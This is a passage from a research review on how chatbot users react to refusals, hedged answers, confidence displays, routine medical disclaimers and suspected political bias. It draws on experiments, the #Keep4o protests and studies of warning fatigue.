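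Rights came up in 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 14.9% of the others. Mentions of grief and betrayal did not clearly differ between the two groups. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% mentioned rights. Lai concludes that the forced loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest, and considers the pattern consistent with reactance. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

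This is weaker evidence than it seems. "You took away our choice" and "we have a right to choose" are nearly the same complaint, so it isn't surprising that they often appear together. Only 72 posts, about 5%, referred explicitly to a loss of choice, although Lai's phrase search probably missed others. The posts also came from just 381 accounts, and people who were quietly disappointed may not have posted.

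In a larger study, threatened freedom played a smaller role. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 23,000 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories. The most common reason was trust and the relationship with the model (36.7%), followed by its style and the quality of its responses (30.6%), users' rights (29.3%) and the lack of an equal replacement (28.2%). About a third of the posts that cited rights gave no other reason. Some people therefore seem to have objected mainly to how OpenAI made the decision, but more missed something they had valued.

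Other online platforms have provoked similar protests. Lai mentions the Reddit blackouts and #DeleteFacebook, and cites research in which compulsory interface changes led to stress, hostile comments and calls to quit. Optional changes with clear settings caused less reactance. Cox and colleagues cite a study in which tools for cutting down on social media provoked reactance when people felt that an interruption didn't suit what they were doing. In each case, people lost or were interrupted in something they had been free to do. A chatbot that has always declined medical questions may not provoke the same response, but one that answered them last week and refuses today might.

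### Can people show too little reactance?

Reactance can protect people from others who try to control them, though most people in this debate assume it is a problem for developers to reduce. If an AI system restricts people's choices for their own good without their noticing, they have no reason to object.

*Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* describes an online experiment in which 137 people had to buy a T-shirt from a web shop. One group shopped without influence from a budgeting app. For the others, the app applied a nudge, a restriction they could undo, a restriction they couldn't undo, or a covert restriction. Participants gave feedback straight after shopping and again after learning how AI can influence decisions. The study reports evidence of a "reactance deficit", meaning that people may fail to react against a highly paternalistic system.

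A calm response has other possible explanations. Few people care deeply about which T-shirt they buy in an experiment, and Brehm expected little reactance when a freedom is unimportant. Some participants may have approved of an app that kept them within a budget. The five groups were also small, with about 27 people in each.

Users do seem to notice some loss of control. In *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, Oh, Nah and Yang surveyed 297 people and found that those who considered their AI applications more autonomous also reported more threat to freedom and more reactance. But they also saw these applications as better personalised, which cancelled out the effect of reactance on their attitudes. People may therefore accept a controlling system because they like what it does for them, and not only because they haven't noticed the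 control.

#Keep4o users noticed some changes that were easy to miss. In September 2025, an OpenAI executive confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. In Wu's data, about 8% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about this kind of intervention, including changes to safety mechanisms and the model's behaviour. But these were devoted users who knew GPT-4o's habits well. Someone who asks one question about painkillers has nothing to compare the answer with.

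Partial compliance is the kind of refusal users are least likely to notice. Some of Zheng and colleagues' participants might have been angrier if they had known what those replies left out. The person with the headache may take the codeine after reading a vague paragraph about alcohol and medicines, without feeling any reactance.

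## What do hedges do to trust and reliance?

Like a warning label, a hedge doesn't withhold anything, so it gives people less cause for reactance than a refusal does. The bigger worry is that hedges will make people stop relying on correct answers. At the extreme, a hedge becomes an inability refusal. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) treats declining to reply as the lowest of five levels of confidence in an answer.

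In experiments, hedges usually make people rely on AI answers somewhat less. This helps when the AI is often wrong, but when it is mostly right, it helps only if the hedges appear mainly on the wrong answers. There is little evidence that current models hedge that precisely.

### The "I'm not sure, but" experiment

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested 404 Americans on eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Participants could look things up wherever they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong. The researchers had adapted these answers from real Microsoft Copilot responses.

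One AI group saw no hedges. In the other two, a random half of the replies began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
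| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but those changes could have been due to chance. Hedging hardly changed people's beliefs about whether the system was competent and honest, although those who saw first-person hedges were less keen to use it.

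When Kim and colleagues compared first-person and impersonal hedges directly, the only significant difference was in willingness to use the system. Their conclusion that first-person hedges have stronger effects is therefore less certain than it sounds. For individual answers, the gap in agreement between unhedged and hedged answers was actually larger in the impersonal group (84.7% versus 70.9%) than in the first-person group (79.5% versus 73.4%), where it could have been due to chance.

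Perhaps the first-person hedge ("I'm not sure") made people warier of the whole system, while the impersonal one ("It's not clear") made them warier of that particular answer. Their explanations fit this idea. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the hedges to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group.

Hedges also prompted some checking. People in the first-person group said they searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Most participants assumed that the AI hedged when it couldn't find a good answer, but a few thought it was protecting itself from blame or following a rule about medical advice. Someone who holds either of those views has little reason to check hedged answers more carefully than others.

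The most accurate group had no AI, mainly because the AI was wrong half the time. On questions the AI answered correctly, people who saw its unhedged answers got 88.5% right, compared with 77.9% for people without AI. On questions it answered incorrectly, they got 33.0% right, compared with 64.7%. These figures imply that if the AI had been right 80% of the time, people would have scored about 77% with its unhedged answers and 75% without AI. The benefit of hedging in this experiment also depended on the AI giving so many wrong answers.

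### When the hedge is all people have to go on

Hedges had a far larger effect in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which used a trivia game with an AI called Marvin. Players saw a question about an obscure capital city and only the beginning of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's..." or "Perhaps it's...". They chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on confident openings about 90% of the time and on doubtful ones about 10%.

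People also relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time. They evidently took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. This resembles the implied truth effect of fact-check labels.

Hedges had such a large effect partly because players saw only the hedge, not the answer, and could look the answer up without penalty. Participants in the medical experiment saw a full paragraph with links after the hedge, which is much closer to what a chatbot user sees. Their 6-point drop is therefore a better guide to everyday use than the 80-point drop among players.

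Zhou and colleagues then let players see Marvin's full answers and learn from experience over 50 rounds. Relying on Marvin earned a point if he was right and lost one if he was wrong. When Marvin sounded confident only when he was right and doubtful only when he was wrong, players made the best choice 97% of the time. In two other versions, the researchers planted five misleading answers among the first 20:

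- **False confidence:** Marvin gave five wrong answers with certainty. Players made the best choice in 76% of the early rounds and 86% of the later ones, although Marvin's wording was reliable by then.
- **False doubt:** Marvin hedged five right answers. Players did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%.

False confidence seems to do more lasting damage than false doubt, which is encouraging for developers who worry that an unnecessary hedge will put people off for good. However, each version had only 25 players, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth to remove people who weren't trying. That exclusion may have made players look better at learning than they were.

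People also judge a hedge by how the system usually talks. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, had 50 people play with two AI agents, one that usually sounded certain and one that usually sounded doubtful. Both also used moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". Players relied on these phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the doubtful agent, presumably because they sounded confident for that agent. In another experiment, people relied on doubtful openings about 15% of the time for questions in college mathematics but 7% of the time for questions about law. So a developer can't assume that a phrase will have the same effect in every product or on every subject.

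Players were also less willing to play another round with the doubtful agent (40%) than with the confident one (74%). A company whose AI hedges honestly may lose users to one whose AI doesn't.

### Is moderate doubt best?

In 2025, Xu and colleagues compared three levels of doubt in an AI's wording. The AI helped 156 people play Codenames, a game in which players work out which words on a board a one-word clue refers to. Medium doubt led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than high or low doubt, whether or not the AI's suggestions were accurate.

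The researchers wrote the middle level as plain text, so it may have been closer to an unhedged answer than to a mild hedge. If so, the result suggests, unsurprisingly, that people dislike both "I really don't know" and "I'm absolutely certain". It wouldn't show that a chatbot should always sound slightly unsure. Codenames is also a word-association game, so players can't check a doubtful suggestion against a reliable source. In the medical experiment, checking was one of the main ways a hedge could help.

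Like a standard disclaimer, expressing the same level of doubt in every answer wouldn't help users identify which ones to check.

### Scores, diagrams and coloured words

Developers can also show doubt with numbers or graphics. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three such displays with 192 people, again using eight hard medical questions and an AI that was wrong half the time. All groups saw the same answers, with the model's doubt shown in different ways:

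- **Whole answer:** a bar with a single uncertainty score.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each.
- **Individual words:** red shading behind each word, darker where the model had been less certain of its choice.

More detail didn't make people more careful. With no display, people agreed with the AI 67% of the time. Shading individual words raised this to 73%, while the other displays left it about the same. The shading made people more likely to accept both right answers (from 83% to 89%) and wrong ones (from 52% to 57%), so it didn't help them tell the two apart.

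The diagram didn't increase agreement, but it reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. However, people who saw it were no more accurate than the others, and they were less confident in their own answers. Another possible explanation is that they took the detailed diagram as evidence that someone had already checked the answer.

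None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. They differed in their graphics and in how the researchers estimated uncertainty, as well as in level of detail. The red shading, for instance, was based on the probability that the model would choose each word. That probability can be low because "usually" and "generally" fit equally well, even when the model's uncertainty doesn't extend to the medical content, so some of the shading was probably irrelevant to whether a user should believe the answer.

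Simpler labels have small effects on first impressions. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most also saw sources, a sign of high or low confidence (a label, a percentage or a sentence in the answer), or both.

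People rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also received 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence markers affected ratings as much as correctness did, even though the markers were unrelated to whether an answer was right.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the type of label no longer affected trust, as we would expect, since participants no longer needed a clue about accuracy. Trust fell by 1.4 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right. On average, it fell further after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones. People may resent a confident mistake more, although trust in the high-confidence answers may also have had further to fall.

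This experiment measured ratings, so it can't show whether anyone would have followed the advice. Every medical answer also ended by recommending a healthcare professional, so the group without labels saw a caveat too. The labels might have made more difference if they had been the only warning.

Users can also misunderstand confidence scores. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A high score could therefore discourage checking by the people who most need to do it.

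### What people type after a hedge

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 AI replies from two public collections of real conversations, together with the user's next message. About three quarters of the replies contained something the user could check and received a relevant response. An AI model sorted these responses by whether the user accepted the answer by carrying on, checked it ("What is your source?") or challenged it ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time.

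The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after a hedged reply than after an unhedged one, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. Both figures are adjusted for topic, model, reply length and position in the conversation. As a hypothetical example, if 10 people checked an unhedged answer for every 70 who accepted it, 11 would check a hedged answer for every 70 who accepted it.

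Refusals were much more strongly associated with pushback. When people were seeking information, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.83 times as high after replies containing a refusal, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 2.93 times as high. In the same invented example, 10 challenges for every 70 acceptances would become about 29.

Neither result shows that the wording caused the response. Models may hedge more on difficult questions, which people would be more likely to check anyway. A person who challenges a refusal may be objecting to a rule or pointing out that the system was wrong to say it couldn't find something, so the association doesn't establish reactance.

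The data also exclude anyone who read a refusal and closed the window, because Biswas and Lin could study only people who replied. If someone read a hedge, checked another website and then carried on chatting, the researchers would have counted that as accepting the answer. Hedges could therefore prompt more checking than the ratio of 1.10 suggests.

The measure of hedging was also crude. The researchers searched replies for words and phrases that express uncertainty, and found them in 62% of replies from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many were probably mild enough for users to miss, which would make the effect of a clear "I'm not sure" look smaller than it is. Refusals, by contrast, were too rare, with only 2,159 among the replies analysed.

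Results also varied by task. When people wanted technical help, they were more likely to check a hedged answer than an unhedged one (1.08) but less likely to challenge it (0.86). Someone who reads "this might be a driver problem" can ask how to find out, while "this is a driver problem" is easier to contradict. If hedging causes this difference, the effect is useful.

### When is a hedge worth it?

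Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Suppose users accept 90% of answers without hedges, 70% of answers when every answer is hedged, and 50% of the hedged answers when only some are, because a rare hedge stands out more. When the chatbot hedges selectively, it hedges 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 10 of its 80 right ones.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
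|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 18 | 72 |
| Every answer hedged | 14 | 56 |
| Selective hedges | 12 | 68 |

Hedging everything avoids 4 errors but loses 16 right answers. Selective hedging avoids 6 errors and loses only 4 right answers, even though the chatbot's knowledge is the same.

If a hedge lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount, a stronger hedge doesn't improve the trade-off. Users reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, and the ratio between the two depends only on how many of the hedged answers are wrong. In this example, hedging everything is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of an answer that wrongly says codeine is safe after a bottle of wine, but probably not of a recipe. Rejecting a right answer can also be dangerous, for example if the answer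 is "don't take codeine".

The calculation assumes that people can't tell which hedged answers are wrong. But some people will check, and checking should lead them to reject more wrong answers than right ones. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests that this happened in their experiment. First-person hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points and of right answers by only 3. Impersonal hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points and of right answers by 12.

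For a chatbot with 80 right answers in 100, first-person hedges on every answer would then avoid about 1.7 errors and lose 2.4 right answers. Impersonal hedges would avoid 3 errors and lose about 9 right answers. These estimates are rough because they come from small subsets of an experiment in which only half of the answers carried hedges. They suggest that checking makes blanket hedging less wasteful, but still not a good substitute for hedging the answers that are likely to be wrong.

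People who doubt a correct answer because it was hedged may still find it elsewhere. Someone who doubts a chatbot's advice on paracetamol, for example, may read the packet leaflet and reach the same conclusion, in which case the unnecessary hedge has only delayed them by a few minutes.

### Do models hedge the right answers?

In older models, hedging was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic multiple-choice questions with four options. The models got 47% of the answers they worded confidently wrong, compared with 68% of those they worded doubtfully. The gap is much larger in the worked example, where 60% of hedged answers and only 7% of the others were wrong.

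Unless the researchers asked them to, these models expressed some degree of confidence or doubt in only 5% of their answers. Zhou and colleagues trace this partly to the human ratings used in training. In several public datasets, hedges appeared in 4.5% of the replies that raters preferred and 5.0% of those they rejected. A publicly available reward model also gave much lower scores to phrases expressing doubt than to plain ones. Training on such ratings would teach a model to leave out expressions of doubt, although people use them quite well when they are reliable.

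In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied 13 more recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to see whether a phrase such as "I think" reflects a consistent level of confidence within a model, even if people would interpret the phrase differently.

The researchers estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new replies contradicted the original. If 3 in 10 did, they put the model's confidence at 70%. They then averaged these figures over all the statements in which the model had used a particular phrase, and tested how well that average predicted the model's confidence the next time it used the phrase.

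The averages worked fairly well for new questions from the same test, but less well for a different test. GPT-5's predictions were off by 11 percentage points on average within a test and 26 points across tests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 8 and 12 points, perhaps partly because its confidence differed little between phrases. "I think" may therefore reflect a different level of confidence in an answer about history than in one about medicine.

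Most models also used different hedges at similar levels of confidence. Their rankings of phrases were fairly consistent across tests, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when the researchers left out unhedged statements. Users probably shouldn't read much into whether a chatbot writes "probably" or "possibly", though whether it hedges at all may still be informative.

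However, this measure captures a model's confidence, not its accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong dose every time would count as fully confident, so hedging that perfectly matched its confidence wouldn't warn anyone about the error. The researchers also instructed the models to hedge when uncertain, so the results don't show how often commercial chatbots hedge in ordinary use, or how many of their mistakes they hedge.

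*What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) reports that users became better at judging which answers were right when researchers reworded the models' explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence. This suggests that the models had useful information about their own reliability that their usual wording didn't convey.

### People who admit they aren't sure

Gaertig and Simmons studied in 2018 how people respond when human advisers admit doubt. In a series of experiments, 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events and then made their own forecasts. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones, but they didn't mind advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one whose advice acknowledged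 uncertainty.

People therefore seem to dislike a hesitant adviser more than uncertain advice. This may help explain why first-person hedges made people less willing to use the AI in the medical experiment, while impersonal ones didn't. "I'm not sure" is about the adviser, whereas "It's not clear" could mean that the evidence is mixed and any competent source would have the same difficulty.

In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues found that telling people a figure was uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in the figure and its source, even though they noticed the uncertainty. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, to test a common worry among public bodies that admitting uncertainty about official figures will make people trust them less. Most of the fall in trust came from uncertainty stated in words rather than as a numerical range.

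Numbers did less well for chatbots. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, percentages led to the lowest initial trust of any type of label, significantly lower than a simple "high confidence" or "low confidence". But these percentages described the chatbot's confidence, whereas a range around an unemployment figure shows how high or low unemployment might be. A patient who sees "85% confident" under an answer about a blood pressure drug still has to guess which part of the answer might be wrong and by how much.

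## Do routine caveats and suspected filtering make people discount accurate warnings?

People may ignore an accurate warning from a chatbot because they have seen too many pointless ones, or because they suspect the company of slanting what its chatbot tells them. Removing the pointless warnings would help people who have stopped reading warnings, but it wouldn't reassure those who suspect the company.

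Research on other kinds of warning shows that people often pay less attention as warnings repeat, but nobody appears to have followed chatbot users long enough to find out whether they do the same. People also become harder for an AI to persuade, even with accurate information, after reading that it is biased against their political party. There is little evidence that refusals or caveats alone make people suspect such bias.

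### Habituation and false alarms

Habituation to a warning means paying less attention to it because it keeps appearing. This can happen even when the warning is accurate, as when a driver stops noticing a road sign on her way to work. In the false-alarm effect, or "cry wolf" effect, people notice the warning but doubt it because earlier ones came to nothing. A new colour or layout might reduce habituation for a while, but it wouldn't make people believe a warning that is usually wrong.

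Suppose a chatbot adds "this could be dangerous, ask a pharmacist" to 100 answers about medicines, and 4 of those answers involve a real danger, such as taking codeine with wine. If each check takes five minutes, checking them all would take more than eight hours and catch four dangers. Few people would do that. Someone who checks one answer in ten, choosing at random because the warnings all look the same, has about a two-in-three chance of missing all four.

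If the chatbot instead warns on only 10 answers, including 3 of the 4 dangerous ones, the share of warnings that point to a real danger rises from 4% to 30%, but one dangerous answer now has no warning. She is still safer overall if she heeds the rarer warnings at least a third more often than the routine ones, for example 14% of the time instead of 10%. That seems easy to achieve. The calculation leaves out the chance that she takes the missing warning as a sign of safety, as readers did with unlabelled false headlines.

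Chatbot users also rarely find out whether a warning was a false alarm. If a warning about ibuprofen accurately describes a 1 in 100 risk, 99 in 100 people who ignore it will still feel fine. If the person with the headache is one of them, she may decide that the chatbot was wrong. Better warnings can therefore reduce the false-alarm effect but probably can't eliminate it.

### Browsers, hospitals and tornadoes

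In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published data on more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox web browsers. Users clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake websites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate. The higher rate fits the false-alarm effect, because certificate warnings often appear on harmless but badly configured sites. But Firefox users clicked past only a third of certificate warnings, so the design of the warning probably matters too.

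These figures measure how often people ignored warnings, but not whether they became more likely to ignore them over time. Anthony Vance and colleagues tested that in a three-week field experiment, published in 2018, on the permission warnings people see when installing phone apps. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks went on, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. This suggests habituation rather than disbelief, since a new look gives people no new reason to believe a warning.

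Doctors and nurses get many automatic alerts while using patient records, and they override a lot of them. In a 2017 study, Jessica Ancker and colleagues analyzed the alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in the United States had received. The clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same patient visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

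However, clinicians did not gradually become less responsive to newly introduced reminders, as they would have if habituation were the main cause. Having too much to read at once seems a better explanation. If chatbot users respond similarly, five caveats in one answer could do more harm than one caveat in each of five answers. But complicated patients generate more reminders and leave clinicians less time, which may account for part of the result.

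During one five-year period, 74% of US tornado warnings were false alarms. An analysis of casualties from 1986 to 2004 found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no sign that false alarms led residents of the southeastern United States to discount tornado warnings. Neither the number of warnings in a county nor the share that were false predicted whether people took protective action. Residents' beliefs about the false-alarm rate had no relation to the real rate, and they generally overestimated how accurate warnings were. Those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who follow warnings closely notice more of the mistakes and take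 the threat more seriously.

The casualty figures come from real tornadoes, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that the analysis missed, so it isn't clear which result is a better guide. The evidence that people habituate to on-screen warnings is fairly good, while the evidence for the false-alarm effect is mixed.

Tornado warnings are also easier to take seriously in one respect, because most people know that a tornado could kill them and can look outside or turn on the television. Someone reading a chatbot's warning about codeine may not know how serious the danger is. If people sometimes stop heeding tornado warnings, they could plausibly stop heeding a chatbot's warnings too. But even if many people in tornado areas keep taking shelter, that doesn't show that chatbot users would be as careful.

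### Do chatbot disclaimers have any effect to lose?

A standard disclaimer may do little even the first time someone sees it. In an experiment published in 2026, 508 German adults read a conversation with a fictional chatbot about the health risks of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its answers might be poor. This group rated the chatbot's trustworthiness and the credibility of its information about the same as people who saw no disclaimer did.

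More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had received this information, but excluding them didn't meaningfully change the results, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. The experiment could have missed a small effect, because it was only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more.

The disclaimer didn't noticeably make people discount the chatbot's statements about sunscreen, which is mildly reassuring because those statements were all correct. If they had been false, the same lack of effect would have been a problem.

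People can also notice a label but be unaffected by it because they already know the information it contains. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Attitudes moved 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label, and 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. Almost 98% of those who saw the label remembered it, but at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

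In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people deal with false answers from AI and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they considered. In one experiment they reviewed, medical students were equally likely to take ChatGPT's diagnostic advice with or without the warning that it can make mistakes. In another, an intervention focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims.

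Warnings about particular weaknesses looked more promising. In three different tasks, people got better at catching an AI's errors when researchers described the kinds of cases it tended to get wrong. Users can use these descriptions, like selective hedges, to decide which answers to check.

Blanchard and colleagues also found that most of these studies measured only whether people relied on an answer, not whether they doubted it or tried to check it. If a warning prompted someone to look an answer up, but they found nothing useful and accepted it anyway, most of the studies would have recorded that the warning had no effect.

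General warnings do sometimes help, though. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which reading a general warning beforehand gave people some protection against a chatbot that tried to change their beliefs. A warning just before a conversation is harder to overlook than small print under a text box, and the participants hadn't already seen it hundreds of times.

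A disclaimer that has no effect could equally have been ineffective from the start, though researchers sometimes treat the lack of effect as evidence of habituation. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that users have learned to ignore disclaimers, based on 378 ratings of short advisory texts by 52 people. Bold text or a banner at the top did not significantly change how much people said a disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one, so the ratings are weak evidence of habituation.

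Some of Todkar's participants said the disclaimer made them trust the information more, because the AI seemed aware of its limits. If many people think this way, a routine disclaimer could have the opposite of its intended effect without annoying anyone. However, trust was high throughout the survey, and a few comments can't show how common this reaction is.

To show habituation, researchers would need to follow people over time. They could give one group a chatbot that adds a caveat to every medical answer and another group a chatbot that warns only about serious dangers. After a month, researchers would show both groups the same accurate warning about codeine and compare how many people heeded it. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a trial of a browser extension that displays risk warnings to ChatGPT and Claude users, calls for longer trials to learn whether people keep paying attention once the novelty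 wears off.

It is plausible that routine caveats teach chatbot users to ignore accurate warnings, but nobody has shown this in a trial. It is also uncertain how far the habit would spread. A user who never reads "AI can make mistakes" under the text box might still notice "don't take codeine tonight" in the middle of an answer. She would probably be more likely to miss it if the chatbot ended every medical answer with a similar paragraph about risks and put the warning there.

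### The decline of medical disclaimers

Newer models give users fewer medical disclaimers to get used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. Disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

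The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues didn't count recommendations to see a doctor, so the decline doesn't mean that models stopped giving cautious advice. They also accessed the models through the interface that software developers use, so their count leaves out notices that companies display in their apps, such as the "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice that ChatGPT users could still see on every visit.

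The reported fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%, doesn't match the figures for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, included disclaimers with 69% of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images. A simple average of the four models would be about 10%, still a decline but a much smaller one.

The old disclaimers were a poor guide to danger in any case. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 81% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, the category that would cover codeine and wine.

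Sharma and colleagues consider the decline in disclaimers a safety problem and want one in every medical answer, worded to reflect how serious the situation is. Varying the wording would help, but putting a disclaimer on every answer would recreate the problem of 100 warnings for 4 dangers. Generic disclaimers seem to do little, so losing most of them may not have done much harm. Losing specific safety warnings would be far worse, but Sharma and colleagues didn't count those.

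### When people think an AI is biased

Suspicion can make people discount information they have read carefully. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held views that most economists reject, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes means one fewer job for a citizen. Participants discussed one of these views with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' position without making anything up.

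Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw no message. Another quarter read a general caveat that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts and shouldn't be treated as the final authority on contested subjects. The remaining two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. One of these groups also saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, and read about his links to it. Altman had given money to both parties, so the researchers could cite real links for both Democratic and Republican participants.

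Without a message, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the message about training data and by 0.86 points after the version that included Altman. That version made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely abandoned their original view also dropped, from 34% to 22%. The general caveat had practically no effect.

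ChatGPT gave these people the economists' position and still persuaded them less, which is good evidence that suspicion can make people discount accurate statements. However, even the most suspicious group's views shifted most of the distance that the others' did, and their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only a tenth of a standard deviation. A political slant could also easily matter on economic policy, so the experiment doesn't show that a Republican who thinks ChatGPT is left-wing would ignore its advice about codeine.

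Other experiments suggest that people need a specific reason to be suspicious. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 Americans that a chatbot came from either a Chinese or an American company. Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, which argued against their view on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Before the conversation, people who thought the chatbot was Chinese considered it less honest and well-meaning (d = 0.26), though just as competent. But the chatbot persuaded both groups about equally.

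Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a much larger effect when they showed some participants their chatbot's actual instructions as well as the AI label. The instructions included the policy the chatbot would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade them. These participants' attitudes moved only 6.3 points, about half as far as in the other groups.

| What people learned about the chatbot | Effect on persuasion | Study |
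|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | No detectable change | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| AI systems can be biased | No detectable change | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| It comes from China, not the United States | No detectable change | Liu and colleagues |
| Its training data favour the other party | 23% less | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| As above, and so do its maker's links | 28% less | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
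| A campaign told it to persuade them and hide the fact | About 50% less | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |

The messages that worked gave people a reason to think the chatbot was slanted on the subject they were discussing. A chatbot's Chinese origin is little reason to suspect slant on whether social media makes people stupid, though it might have mattered more in a conversation about Taiwan. The hidden instructions were the strongest reason, so it was sensible for people to be less persuaded after reading them.

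These reactions don't look much like reactance. People who read about the hidden instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but their anger stayed below 2 out of 7. Participants who read that ChatGPT favoured the other party and was run by someone with links to it also argued more. They wrote longer messages and were no more dismissive, the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned to ignore the chatbot. A politer tone probably wouldn't reduce this resistance much, because people were responding to what they believed about the source.

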